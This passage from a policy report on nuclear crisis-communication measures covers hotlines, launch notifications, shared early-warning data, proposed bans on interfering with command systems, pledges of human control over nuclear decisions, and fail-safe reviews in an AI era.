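
Hotlines give governments a way to carry out such promises. The United States proposed direct links between capitals in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A hotline costs very little, but it helps only if both sides use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it for two days, although the two armies had a hotline. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

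A denial over the hotline is weak evidence by itself, because an attacker would deny it too. The accused state can offer stronger evidence by taking steps that an attacker would avoid, such as keeping its bombers on the ground where satellites can see them.

Launch notifications prevent accidents like the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Earlier agreements covered only some long-range launches, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. The 1988 agreement requires at least a day's notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The channel still worked in November 2024, when Russia warned the United States shortly before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. One drawback is that routine notification by both sides makes any unannounced launch more alarming, including a fake one, which would come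 without notice.

Sharing warning data would let officers from both sides compare what their sensors show. Americans and Russians did this in Colorado over New Year 2000, when they feared computers would fail as the date changed. Later that year the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Shared data is more convincing than a denial, though the state that received the warning might suspect the accused state of altering the data it shared. Data from a third country with its own satellites would be harder to dismiss.

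Other proposals would ban interference with nuclear command systems. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, suggested an agreement to ban cyber intrusions into them. It would be hard to verify, because a spy who only wants to read a network and a saboteur who wants to falsify its data may break in the same way. Intelligence agencies would also have to give up a valuable source. Until it expired in February 2026, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

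In November 2024, the United States and China stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This safeguard imposes almost no burden, but it does little against an alarm meant to deceive the human in control. The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which seems to cover assessing a warning. Neither promise is legally binding or provides for inspections.

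| Measure | States | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of interference with warning systems (1971) | United States, Russia | Appears to be in force, no end date |
| Urgent consultations (1973) | United States, Russia | Appears to be in force, no end date |
| Notice of missile launches (1988) | United States, Russia | Appears to be in force |
| Centre for shared warning data (2000) | United States, Russia | Never opened |
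| Ban on interfering with verification satellites (New START) | United States, Russia | Expired in February 2026 |
| Ban on interfering with nuclear command systems | None | Proposed |
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2022) | United States, Britain, France | Political promise |
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | United States, China | Political promise |

A treaty banning interference would bind only the governments that join it, not terrorist groups or hackers. At most, it could oblige those governments to stop such groups on their own territory. Hotlines and notifications are more useful against such groups because they do not depend on the instigator's consent. They help the warned state and the accused state compare evidence, no matter who deceived them.

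### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent *fail-safe reviews*, which look for ways that nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that AI makes new reviews necessary because earlier ones were based on the assumption that engineers could test a system fully and that it would then behave as designed. It also argues that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and that many who run nuclear forces do not understand AI.

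As far as is publicly known, the United States has done the most to review its nuclear safeguards. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led a fail-safe review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence law for fiscal 2022. The later review's detailed findings do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how closely the reviewers looked at learned classifiers or deliberate deception. No other nuclear-armed state seems to have published the results of such a review.

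The congressional audit of the 1979 and 1980 alarms suggests that outside scrutiny is worthwhile. A review today would have to give outsiders access to some of a state's most closely guarded software, and its report would be useful to an instigator. The report would also go out of date whenever engineers retrained a classifier.
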